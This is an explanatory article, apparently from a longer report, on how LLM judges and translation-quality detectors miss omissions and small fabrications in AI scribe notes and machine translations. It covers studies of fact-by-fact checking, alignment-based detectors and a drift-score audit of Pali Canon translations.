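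Buyers should therefore ask for the reviewing instructions along with the error rate, and preferably apply the same instructions to every product. Fox and colleagues have released their method for anyone to use. The searches and reviews cost about $530 for all 565 notes, or less than a dollar per note. A hospital that used the method on real patients would have to send full transcripts to two AI companies, which requires privacy approval.

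It would also need a trustworthy transcript. The study's consultations came with transcripts made independently of the scribes' speech recognition. A hospital that used the scribe's transcript instead would also have to keep the recordings to find speech recognition errors.

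## Why automatic checkers miss omissions, and what helps

A doctor can rarely compare every AI-written note with its transcript, so an LLM judge usually does it instead. The Composo team that counted errors in 565 scribe notes also tested whether such judges notice when a note leaves something out (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*).

### Notes with one known omission

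To measure how many omissions a judge finds, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. One approach is to compare the scribe's notes with notes clinicians have already written for the same consultations, and count anything that appears only in the clinician's note as an omission. This works only if the clinicians' notes are complete.

Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could affect the patient's care or a reader's understanding of the case. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The most common discrepancy was a missing fact, but some notes turned a guess, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a firm diagnosis.

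The exact numbers depend on a strict model reviewer, and the notes in one collection were brief by design. But if a clinician's note omits a patient's allergy, an AI scribe scored against that note won't lose marks for leaving it out too.

The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. Claude Opus 5 listed the facts in each consultation, with a supporting quotation for every fact, without seeing any of the notes. Three further model reviews checked each list. In a test on consultations the researchers had written themselves, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. The researchers then corrected the clinicians' notes against the new lists. Each corrected note served as the "clean twin" of one or more flawed copies.

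Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. Of 126 attempts to delete every mention of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The finished benchmark has 500 flawed notes. Of these, 298 lack the main statement of one fact, and 202 contain one addition or alteration. The results below exclude five of the notes with omissions because an earlier experiment had used those consultations.

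### Eight judges, one weakness

All eight judges in the main test used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and had to answer without reasoning first. They differed in what the prompt told them to check (only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing), in how they answered (yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10), and in whether the researchers asked once or eight times.

The main measure is how often a judge rated the flawed note below its error-free version, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would score 50%. The eight judges scored 79–94% on added or altered content but only 50–63% on omissions. Even the best judge gave both notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs.

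This comparison makes the judges look better than they would in practice, where nobody has a clean version of the same note to compare with. Fox and colleagues therefore also tested them on single notes, and considered a check usable only if it wrongly flagged at most 10% of clean notes. None of the eight met that limit while also flagging notes with omissions reliably more often than clean ones.

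Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, showed the same weakness when it ran two of the eight designs. It scored 95% and 96% on added or altered content, and 55% and 68% on omissions. One of the two designs also checked single notes, where it found about 20% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2% of clean notes. The gap is therefore not unique to GPT-5.4, but how many omissions a judge finds depends on the model. Gemini had an advantage because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

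The best of the eight designs scored 83% on a separate set of errors that physicians had labelled, which gives the result for added and altered content some outside support. The omission result still lacks such support, because nobody outside the team has confirmed that clinicians would consider these missing facts failures of the note.

### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

A judge can check a statement such as "allergic to aspirin" against the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To find one, the judge has to identify the missing fact with nothing in the output pointing to it.

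Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap when language models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, although this figure comes from only one review setup.

Models can miss omissions even when they have the complete original beside the shortened copy. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, and asked 14 models to list what was missing. A short program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. These models are from early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current ones would do.

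The researchers also tested three of the models on the reverse task, finding lines that had been added. On poems, all three scored about 99.5%, whereas their scores for missing lines ranged from 30% to 74%. Part of this gap may exist because the added lines came from Harry Potter, so a model could probably recognise them as out of place without comparing the two versions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because a deletion leaves nothing for their attention mechanism to attend to. When they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, Claude's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the other two models improved proportionally more. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. Nor are markers a practical remedy, since placing them correctly requires already knowing where the omissions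 are.

### Asking the same question differently

The eight designs also show that changing how a judge answers helps little. Each row of this table differs from the row above in one way.

| Judge | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
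| Also checks for missing content | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Gives a score instead of yes or no | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Asked eight times, scores combined | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Asking the judge about missing content made it flag four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many clean notes. Asking for a score instead made it flag fewer of both. Asking eight times improved the ranking a little, but the judge still flagged both kinds of note at similar rates.

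Rewording the prompt had a small effect. A commercial judge from Composo, whose instructions include the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors", flagged 16.4% of notes with omissions. It flagged 13.1% without that exclusion and 25.6% with a new instruction to report clinically important omissions. All three versions wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes, so the new instruction improved detection without adding false flags, but the false-flag rate was still above the 10% limit.

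The researchers then tried GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that do better. The best rewrite of the ordinary question raised the paired score on omissions by 7.3 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 new consultations the gain was 0.4 points, far less than the original judge's score varied between runs.

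Letting the judge reason at length before answering helped more, raising the paired score of a plain scoring prompt from 57.0% to 67.0% on those 47 consultations. But scores on added and altered content also rose, and the gap between those errors and omissions widened.

### Checking one fact at a time

Giving the judge a list of specific things to look for worked better. In an invented consultation, a man says that he hit his head on Sunday and has had a headache since. He takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and works as a gardener. The doctor sends him for a head scan that day. The scribe's note reads: "Hit head on Sunday. Headache since. Sent for head scan today."

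The transcript supports all three sentences, so an ordinary judge may well pass the note. A fact-by-fact check starts from the transcript instead:

1. List the facts in the transcript without looking at the note.
2. Grade each fact by how much its loss would matter.
3. Look for each fact in the note.
4. Flag the note if a critical fact is absent.

| Fact in the transcript | Importance | In the note? |
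|---|---|---|
| He hit his head on Sunday | Critical | Yes |
| He has had a headache since | Critical | Yes |
| He takes warfarin | Critical | No |
| He works as a gardener | Supporting | No |
| The doctor is sending him for a scan today | Critical | Yes |

The check flags this note because of the warfarin, which makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. The missing occupation doesn't trigger a flag, since a good note can leave it out. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, they found 59.0% of omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

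The last step matters because an average would hide the omission. A real consultation produced about 38 facts, so losing one lowers the share present by less than three percentage points. The average share present was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions. With 2.1% of clean notes wrongly flagged under either method, using the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6%.

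The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 57.0% to 63.4%. Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 78.6%.

The test may favour this method, because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, and used Claude Opus 5 for both. They answer that a much simpler fact-by-fact check, with different prompts and GPT-5.4 listing the facts, did about as well on the paired measure. The study's lead author, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact check and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the fact-by-fact check every time. The simpler check's result is better evidence, because this reviewer was not independent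 of the study.

Naming the thing to look for doesn't always help, at least with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 452 photographs of objects edited to remove one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle, and asked whether that part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for only 40–70% of the edited photographs, although they were right about 94–100% of the originals. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70.1%. People scored 98%, but the benchmark included only photographs that most of its annotators had judged correctly. The models may have relied on what a kettle normally looks like, much as a transcription model can replace an odd spelling with the common one it expects.

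### Two versions and their costs

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of fact-by-fact checking. One uses separate steps. Claude lists the facts, GPT-5.5 removes doubtful ones and grades the rest, and GPT-5.4 looks for each remaining fact in the note. GPT-5.5 then rechecks any that seem absent.

The other version is a single prompt that tells GPT-5.4 to mentally list the important facts, check the note for each, and give a score out of 10. GEPA wrote this prompt in an earlier run, where it did poorly because the judge couldn't reason before scoring. When the judge could reason, it gave nearly every clean note a 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

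| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions found | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 66.1% | 97.8% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs less, although the difference in cost is smaller than it looks in the table. Its 36.9% result comes from a majority vote over three runs, which would cost about $0.14 per note. The separate steps would cost about the same if a service checked four notes from each consultation, because it would list and grade the facts only once.

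The evidence that the benefit comes from listing facts is weaker for the single prompt. A plain prompt allowed the same amount of reasoning ranked the pairs about equally well (67.0% against 66.9%). The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would also give clean notes a 10, so some or all of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning.

A flag from the separate steps is easier to act on than a score. A doctor who reads "warfarin missing" can correct the note in seconds, but a doctor who sees a score of 9 has to reread the whole note against the transcript.

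The separate steps are poor at detecting fabrications. If the scribe had added "No loss of consciousness" to the head injury note, all five answers in the table of facts would have stayed the same. Anyone using this version needs another judge to check that the transcript supports each statement in the note. The single prompt checks in both directions, which explains its high score on added and altered content.

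Neither version can find anything that the speech recogniser left out of the transcript.

### What this means for 1,000 notes

Of the 565 scribe notes counted, 15.4% had a confirmed omission. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would have one and 846 would not. The table applies the benchmark results to those 1,000 notes.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions found | 38 | 57 |
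| Notes with omissions missed | 116 | 97 |
| Clean notes wrongly flagged | 23 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 52% |

With the single prompt, a doctor would have to reread 109 notes, and about half would have an omission. That is a better use of time than rereading notes at random. But 97 of the other 891 notes would also have omissions, so passing the check lowers the chance that a note has an omission only from 15.4% to 10.9%.

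### Results on real scribe notes

The benchmark's error rates, on which these figures rely, don't apply to notes from commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 261 of the 565 scribe notes, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the earlier review had confirmed no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions but also 44.2% of the others. The separate steps flagged 51.7% and 22.4%. At these rates, in 1,000 notes, the single prompt would flag 131 of the 154 with omissions but also wrongly flag about 374 others, so a doctor would have to reread about half of the 1,000.

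The clean notes in the benchmark were unusually complete because the researchers had corrected them against a list of facts. At least about 90% of them scored 10 with the single prompt, compared with 56% of the scribe notes that had no confirmed errors. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the earlier review used strict criteria for confirming errors.

The single prompt did better when it flagged only scores below 8. It then found 32.2% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others, while the best ordinary judge found 29.9% and wrongly flagged 9.8%. The researchers chose the new threshold using the same notes, so it might do worse on other notes. At the original threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would need to set the threshold using notes from the scribe it uses.

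The researchers did not reset the rule for the separate steps, so no setting of that version is known to keep false alarms below 10% on real notes. Still, it flagged 45 notes that had omissions, and about three quarters of those flags named the fact that the earlier review had found missing. That share is approximate because it comes from a simple comparison of wording.

### Facts that appear elsewhere in the note

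Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere. Suppose the head injury note leaves warfarin off the medication list but includes "Scan today because he takes warfarin" in the plan. The check finds warfarin in the note and doesn't flag the omission. A pharmacist who reads only the medication list won't see that the patient takes warfarin.

The benchmark has 57 such notes. The separate steps flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about as often as it flags clean notes. More reasoning didn't help.

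These omissions are less serious than the others, because someone who reads the whole note can usually recover the fact. But in 55 of the 61 cases the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. They suggest checking each section of the note separately, so that a fact under the wrong heading would count as missing from the right one. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would require deciding where each fact belongs, which is harder than deciding whether the note contains it.

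## Small additions in commercial machine translation

Added words in a translation should be easier to find than missing ones, but they aren't always errors. Languages rarely match word for word, and good translators sometimes add a short explanation. Errors were seldom hard to tell from legitimate additions in older neural systems, because the fabrications often filled the whole sentence.

### Whole-sentence fabrications

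In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) described two kinds of hallucination. Detached output is fluent but unrelated to the source. One German sentence about the need for thorough checks became a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Oscillatory output repeats itself. A sentence about production reaching 30 million pizzas became one that mentioned the US three times and omitted pizza.

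Mismatched training data can cause a system to produce translations unrelated to the source. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrongly paired sentences to a training set of 160,000 pairs, and one of the resulting systems translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's remark about a victory. Memorisation also made a system more likely to produce unrelated translations. The researchers took the 100 training sentences that their system had memorised most strongly and tried adding each of 30 common words to the front. For 51 of these sentences, at least one word triggered an unrelated translation, compared with 1 of 100 randomly chosen sentences.

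Such failures were rare in ordinary use. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched about 1.3 million German–English translations with several detectors and gave 3,415 suspicious ones to professional translators, who found that 294 were fabrications and about 60% were correct. In one fabrication, a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel near the station. Some sentences recurred, much as "thanks for watching" does in Whisper's output. Vasileva and Sim later counted 104 copies of "The staff were very friendly and helpful" among the examples they took from this collection.

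### Low probability as a warning

The best warning that needed no human translation was already available as a by-product of translating. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the system had given to the tokens it wrote:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

Here L is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability of the first token. A low score identified fabrications about as well as COMET, a quality measure that compares the output with a human translation.

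When Guerreiro and colleagues reran their system with random parts switched off, fabrications tended to change more than other translations did, probably because a system that has stopped drawing on the source text has little basis for choosing one sentence over another. This suggested a remedy, so they generated ten alternatives for each of 200 low-scoring translations and kept the one that an automatic quality check rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%.

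An average is much less useful for detecting small additions than for detecting wholly invented sentences. Suppose a system gives each of the 20 tokens in a sound translation a probability of 0.8. The score, converted back to a probability, is 0.8. If the system invents the whole sentence and gives each token only 0.3, the score is 0.3, which is easy to tell apart from 0.8. But if it adds two invented tokens at 0.3 to the sound translation, the score falls only to 0.73. An addition that the language prior makes very likely might not lower the score at all.

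### HalOmi and the limits of a single score

The early results came from one language pair. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) provides a test set covering 18 translation directions: English to and from eight other languages, and Spanish to and from Yoruba. Professional translators marked every fabricated word in the translations and every omitted word in the sources. They also recorded whether each error covered one or two words, a larger part of the sentence or nearly all of it.

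One Meta model, NLLB-200, produced all the translations, and Dale and colleagues deliberately included many that looked bad, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The collection is more useful for comparing detectors, because it separates fabrications from omissions.

*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists detectors' scores on this test set. The scores measure how often a detector correctly ranks two translations by severity, and guessing would give about 50%. In the ten directions between English and widely used languages, average token probability scored 88% for fabrications but only 54% for omissions, because omitted words leave no tokens to lower the average. It scored 70% for fabrications in the six directions between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba.

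Quality estimation, which scores a translation against its source without a human translation, misses different errors. Guerreiro and colleagues found that COMET-QE, a leading model of this kind at the time, detected ordinary errors but missed most of the complete fabrications. Keeping only the low-probability warnings that COMET-QE confirmed would have lost nearly 80% of the fabrications those warnings caught.

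Newer versions still struggle with partial errors. In *M²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran two of them on HalOmi. Both reliably recognised terrible and near-perfect translations but often gave high scores to fluent translations that conveyed only part of the source. A language model's average probability tracked the amount of surviving content more consistently. But that comparison measured how much of the source survived, so a complete translation with two invented words could still have counted as fully faithful.

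### Four types of added content

Vasileva and Sim, who work at the commercial translation provider Language Weaver, noticed the problem in their own quality checks. Their quality estimation model was rating some translations "Good" that people had rated only "Adequate". Human translators confirmed that the model was missing content that language models had added. Vasileva and Sim sorted such additions into four types:

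| Type | What the output contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The same word, phrase or symbol many times | "aspetta" (Italian for "wait"), over and over |
| Detached | Little or nothing from the source | An apology for not translating a sentence with swear words |
| Partially detached | A translation and a chunk of other text | "Translation into Italian:" in front of the translation |
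| Minimally detached | A translation with a couple of extra words | "North Korea's" where the source names no country |

Most readers would notice a loop, an apology or a label, so the last type of addition is the most likely to be a silent failure. In the North Korea example, the Dutch translation replaced "its" with the country's name. A sentence about a nuclear program could also be about Iran, and a Dutch reader would have no reason to suspect that the name was a guess. Vasileva and Sim point out that such an insertion could be politically sensitive.

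### Two ways to detect additions

Their first detector is a quality estimation model with extra training:

1. They took a multilingual language model and trained it on about 850,000 translations with quality labels, covering 29 language pairs. It learned to give each translation a score from 0 to 2.
2. They trained it further on translations with artificial additions in 13 language pairs, so that it would give lower scores to translations with unsupported content.
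3. They chose the score below which it should report an addition.

The second detector uses word alignment, which matches each word of a translation to the source words it renders:

1. An alignment program represents every word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs source and target words with similar numbers.
2. The detector goes through the translation and notes every word without a partner.
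3. If two or more unmatched words stand next to each other, it flags the translation.

The same comparison in the other direction, from source to translation, can look for omissions.

Vasileva and Sim tested both detectors on several collections, three of which appear in this table.

| Test set | Segments with additions | Quality estimation: precision | Quality estimation: recall | Alignment: precision | Alignment: recall |
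|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest additions, English to Italian | 22 of 197 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Larger chunks from an automatic editing system | 22 of 44 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixed examples from product development | 239 of 955 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Quality estimation found 4 of the 22 smallest additions and raised no false alarms. Alignment found 17, including those 4, but also flagged 59 of the 175 segments that had no labelled addition. A reviewer who checked all 76 flagged segments would find 17 additions, compared with about eight in 76 segments chosen at random.

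These figures are rough because there are only 22 labelled examples. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 57% to 90% for alignment and about 7% to 39% for quality estimation. The perfect precision of quality estimation is based on only four flags.

On the mixed development examples, however, alignment found fewer additions than quality estimation did and raised far more false alarms. This may be partly because these examples included Chinese translations, whereas Vasileva and Sim had tuned the aligner specifically for English and Italian in the test of small additions. Counting a flag from either method raised recall on the development examples to 0.75, but only 36% of those flags were correct.

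Training on artificial errors also helped the quality estimation model less than one might expect. In another test, Vasileva and Sim added phrases such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:" to the start of 695 translations. Alignment flagged all of them, while quality estimation flagged 22%.

### One-word additions

Alignment missed five of the smallest additions, each a single word according to Vasileva and Sim. In one, a view of the sea became "breathtaking". In another, a large colour screen also became bright. These words sound natural in advertising, but they add claims about a product that the seller never made.

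A detector that flagged every unmatched word would catch more small additions, but Vasileva and Sim found that it raised too many false alarms. Articles, prepositions and auxiliary verbs often have no direct counterpart in another language.

Aligners can also hide a fabrication by pairing it with a word in the source. Huang and colleagues explain that most alignment programs are built on the assumption that the translation is correct. If a system translates "cat" as "dog", the aligner may pair the two because it has no better match. Similarly, an aligner might pair "North Korea" with "its", leaving no unmatched words to flag.

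Huang and colleagues therefore added a "null" word that any number of real words can pair with. They set its distance from every word to roughly the typical distance between source and target words, so a translated word pairs with it when no source word is close enough. On HalOmi, the best ordinary aligners scored 72% at detecting fabrications, and this method scored 79%. The score for omissions stayed at 79%.

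The null word helped much less where the aligner had learned little about the language. The sentence-level score for fabrications was 91% for widely used languages and 67% for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The method identified individual fabricated words less well than one that uses the translation system's internal state.

### Additions that help the reader

Some unmatched words belong in the translation. Vasileva and Sim describe an English text that mentions the "NSW government architect". The Italian version expands this to "New South Wales", which an Italian reader is more likely to understand. The detector flagged "del New South", apparently because it had matched "NSW" only to "Wales". It also flagged a translation that turned "A&E" into the Italian for "emergency room". In a third example, "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner".

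Human translators also make small additions, which translation scholars call explicitation. *PETra* (Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) contains about 3,000 examples from translated TED talks and European Parliament debates in 12 language pairs. Translators had added "(Arizona)" after "Tucson", put "(193 km)" after "120 miles" and changed "President Carter" to "American President Carter". Osmelak and colleagues found candidates by looking for translated words with no counterpart in the source, which the alignment detector treats as possible errors.

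Such a detector can't distinguish "American President Carter" from "North Korea's nuclear program", because both add a country that the source sentence doesn't name. The first addition is safe because the name identifies the man. The second is correct only if "its" refers to North Korea, which an earlier sentence may or may not make clear. A checker would need that earlier text, and sometimes outside knowledge, to tell a helpful addition from a guess.

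In one HalOmi example, an English sentence calls Newt Gingrich a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation gives the chamber its full name, "Cámara de Representantes". Human annotators marked "de Representantes" as a fabrication. Under a looser standard, those words would count as good translation, and a detector that did not flag them would score better.

However, Vasileva and Sim attributed only 3 of the 59 false alarms in the test of small additions to explicitation. Other false alarms came from ordinary differences in wording or from bad alignments. For instance, the Italian translation rendered "get" as "avranno a disposizione" (literally "will have at their disposal"), and the aligner failed to connect all three words to it. In another segment, "keeping our fingers crossed" became "keeping our fingers crossed and hoping", and Vasileva and Sim found it hard to decide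 whether that was an error.

Better alignment could therefore remove many false alarms without solving the harder problem of judging added explanations. That problem may be growing. The 197 test segments were language model translations from 2023, while the "New South Wales", "emergency room" and "Al's shop" examples came from newer models on different texts. Vasileva and Sim did not count how often the newer models add explanations.

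They suggest having people review the flagged translations and training a better detector on the ones found to be correct. Osmelak and colleagues have already trained a classifier to recognise explicitation, with 88% accuracy for German. But their annotators discarded mistranslations, so the classifier learned to distinguish explanations from ordinary translation but not from fabricated additions.

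### Languages with less training data

Commercial translation systems still produce large fabrications. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several GPT, Gemini and Claude models on pandemic information in 36 languages. Only GPT-5.4-mini produced output for every language in both directions. Its translations into English from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, scored 17 on a measure of overlap with human translations, and Google Translate's scored 34. Bansal and colleagues consider 45 the minimum for usable text. For a reader who knows no Dinka, a refusal is safer than a fluent fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, returned nothing or otherwise failed so often on Dinka that Bansal and colleagues classed the language as unsupported for that model.

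Detectors are harder to build for such languages because few people have labelled errors in them. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tried to solve this problem for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, by creating the errors themselves. They took 7,500 Sinhala sentences with English translations and altered the English by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, reversing who did what to whom, or having a model rewrite the sentence at random. A language model trained on the results marked the altered words with precision and recall both about 84%.

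Because every alteration was made in the English, the detector might have learned to spot odd English without using the Sinhala. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked this by pairing correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged all of these pairs, compared with 4.5% of the matching pairs, so it does use the Sinhala. But a version trained on the English alone did fairly well, which suggests that the artificial errors were partly recognisable from their wording.

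The researchers then ran eight translation systems on 1,485 Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. No one checked these flags, so the number of real errors is unknown. If the detector wrongly flagged correct translations at the same 4.5% rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms per system. That is more than the 51 flags for the system with the fewest, so all 51 could be mistaken.

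Some false alarms probably come from grammar. Everyday Sinhala often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and English usually requires one. When a translator supplies "he" or "they", the detector may flag the pronoun because it has no counterpart in the source. English needs the pronoun, but if the Sinhala doesn't show who acted, "he" may be as unsupported as "North Korea's".

The detector also flagged 22 to 97 translations per system that had normal probability and a meaning apparently close to the source. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke see these as evidence that a check based on probability alone would miss confident fabrications. The link between low probability and the detector's flags was weakest for the best systems. This could mean that better systems make their remaining errors with more confidence, or that more of the flags on their output are false alarms. Only people who read both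 Sinhala and English could determine which explanation is right.

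## Dropped passages in long translations: four models on the Pali Canon

A long translation can lose whole sentences or paragraphs, and someone who can't read the source is unlikely to notice. The four likely causes are that the model favours short outputs, reaches its output limit, skips parts of a repetitive text, or starts summarising instead of translating. The evidence that these causes affect current models is uneven.

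### Models that favour short outputs

Every extra token lowers the probability of a translation, so a short translation can outscore a complete one. Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne measured the size of this effect in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, using a system that translated 2,169 English sentences into German.

Such systems normally use beam search, which extends a few promising partial translations token by token and drops the rest, so it may miss the translation the model scores highest. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slower search that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower a translation's score, so their program can abandon any partial translation that already scores worse than the best complete one found so far.

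The highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. With a larger, better system, the figure was still 25.8%. Ordinary beam search returned no empty translations, and its output was about the right length, but only because it failed to find the highest-scoring output. Banning very short translations didn't remove the bias, because many of the new highest-scoring translations were only 30–50% as long as the source.

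These systems date from about 2018, so the experiment can't show whether current language models have the same bias. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) found almost no length errors in single-sentence translations by language models given a few example translations in the prompt, whereas mT5-small, a small model trained specifically for the task, produced translations that were too short in 48% of cases. But the older systems also produced translations of normal length in ordinary use, so normal lengths don't rule out a hidden bias toward shorter ones.

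### Output limits and summaries

Every model has a maximum output length, and a translation that reaches it stops. Software can often detect this because the company running the model usually reports why the output ended. Yu (2026), in *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation*, describes a system that rejects any translation reported to have reached the limit.

Text can also go missing before a model reaches its limit. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had seven open models translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Most models did much worse with pieces of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and missing or added sentences were a significant part of the problem. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM-9B wrote a summary instead of a translation. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, was much more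 stable. The test covered only one book, and all seven models date from 2024.

Some stronger models seem to have the same problem. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from 2025 that strong proprietary models leave out significant content when they translate very long documents. The paper's own test documents were only about 2,000 words long.

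The usual remedy is to translate a document in chunks. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) split documents into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. When Qwen2.5-7B translated TED talks out of English, chunking raised its score for overlap with human translations from 25.9 to 30.0, but it made almost no difference when the model translated into English. The researchers measured overall quality and did not count missing sentences, so the gain may be unrelated to omissions.

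A newer model also did better with chunks on a related task. In *When Do Agents Help?*, Metzger (2026) asked a language model to match each segment of classical texts to the corresponding words in existing English translations. On ten long discourses, the model recovered 71% of human editors' matches when given each discourse in a single request, and 93% when given it in chunks. But Metzger used the editors' matches to decide where to cut, and a new translation wouldn't have these. Chunking also kept the model from seeing translator's notes from distant parts of the text, so length may not explain the whole difference.

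### Repetition in the source

The Pali Canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism, repeats long formulas and lists, and editors and translators often replace the repeats with an ellipsis. This makes omissions hard to judge, because a model that leaves out the third copy of a formula may have made a mistake or followed the convention.

A model may also copy an ellipsis from the Pali when the reader needs the full text. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) audited Pali translations by four recent models. Reviewers attributed 71 of 338 errors to abbreviations that the model had not resolved. Most were minor. The audit doesn't show how often repetition makes a model lose its place, because the researchers removed highly repetitive passages beforehand.

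### Four models on 1,700 passages

The audit tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 in May 2026. Each model translated 1,700 passages, for a total of 6,800 translations. Bhikkhu Sujato, Thanissaro Bhikkhu and Bhikkhu Bodhi had each already translated every passage.

The passages were short, with a median of 34 Pali words. The models received them in batches but had to translate each one separately, so the audit can show whether these models drop text from short passages, but not whether they drop more from a long document.

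Reviewing all 6,800 translations would have been a lot of work, so Metzger and colleagues first calculated a drift score for each:

1. An embedding model converted the three human translations and the model's translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. The researchers averaged the lists for the three human translations to find their centre.
3. They measured how far the model's translation was from that centre, and divided this by the average distance of the human translations from it.

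drift = distance of the model's translation from the centre ÷ average distance of the human translations from the centre

If the human translations are 0.2 from the centre on average and the model's is 0.5 away, the drift is 2.5. A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from the centre as a typical human one.

The drift score measures how unusual a translation is, and an unusual translation can be correct. In one passage, a monk explains that he begs for food without first enjoying worldly pleasures because he doesn't know when his time will run out. A model's compact translation got the meaning right but had a drift of 4.67. In another passage, the daughters of Māra, the Buddha's adversary, promise to capture the Buddha for their father. A model wrote that they would capture their father, and this mistranslation had a drift of only 2.48.

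Metzger and colleagues therefore used drift to choose which translations to review, not to label errors. They sent the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 to three other language models, which compared each one with the Pali and the human versions and decided by majority vote. An error counted as major if it would seriously mislead someone who relied on the translation.

### What the review found

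The share of translations with a major error rose from 7.9% in the lowest band of drift to 51.6% in the highest. Most of that rise came from Grok. The last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, excludes Grok.

| Drift | Translations reviewed | Major errors, all four models | Major errors, without Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 13.6% | 9.0% |
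| Above 3.0 | 124 | 51.6% | 7.1% |

For the other three models, a drift above 3.0 was hardly a stronger warning of major errors than a drift of 1.5. Only 42 of their translations had a drift above 3.0, and three of those (7.1%) had major errors, so the rate is imprecise. Still, drift may be much more useful for detecting a model that is failing badly than for finding a good model's occasional serious errors.

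| Model | Translations reviewed | Major errors | Average length compared with human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
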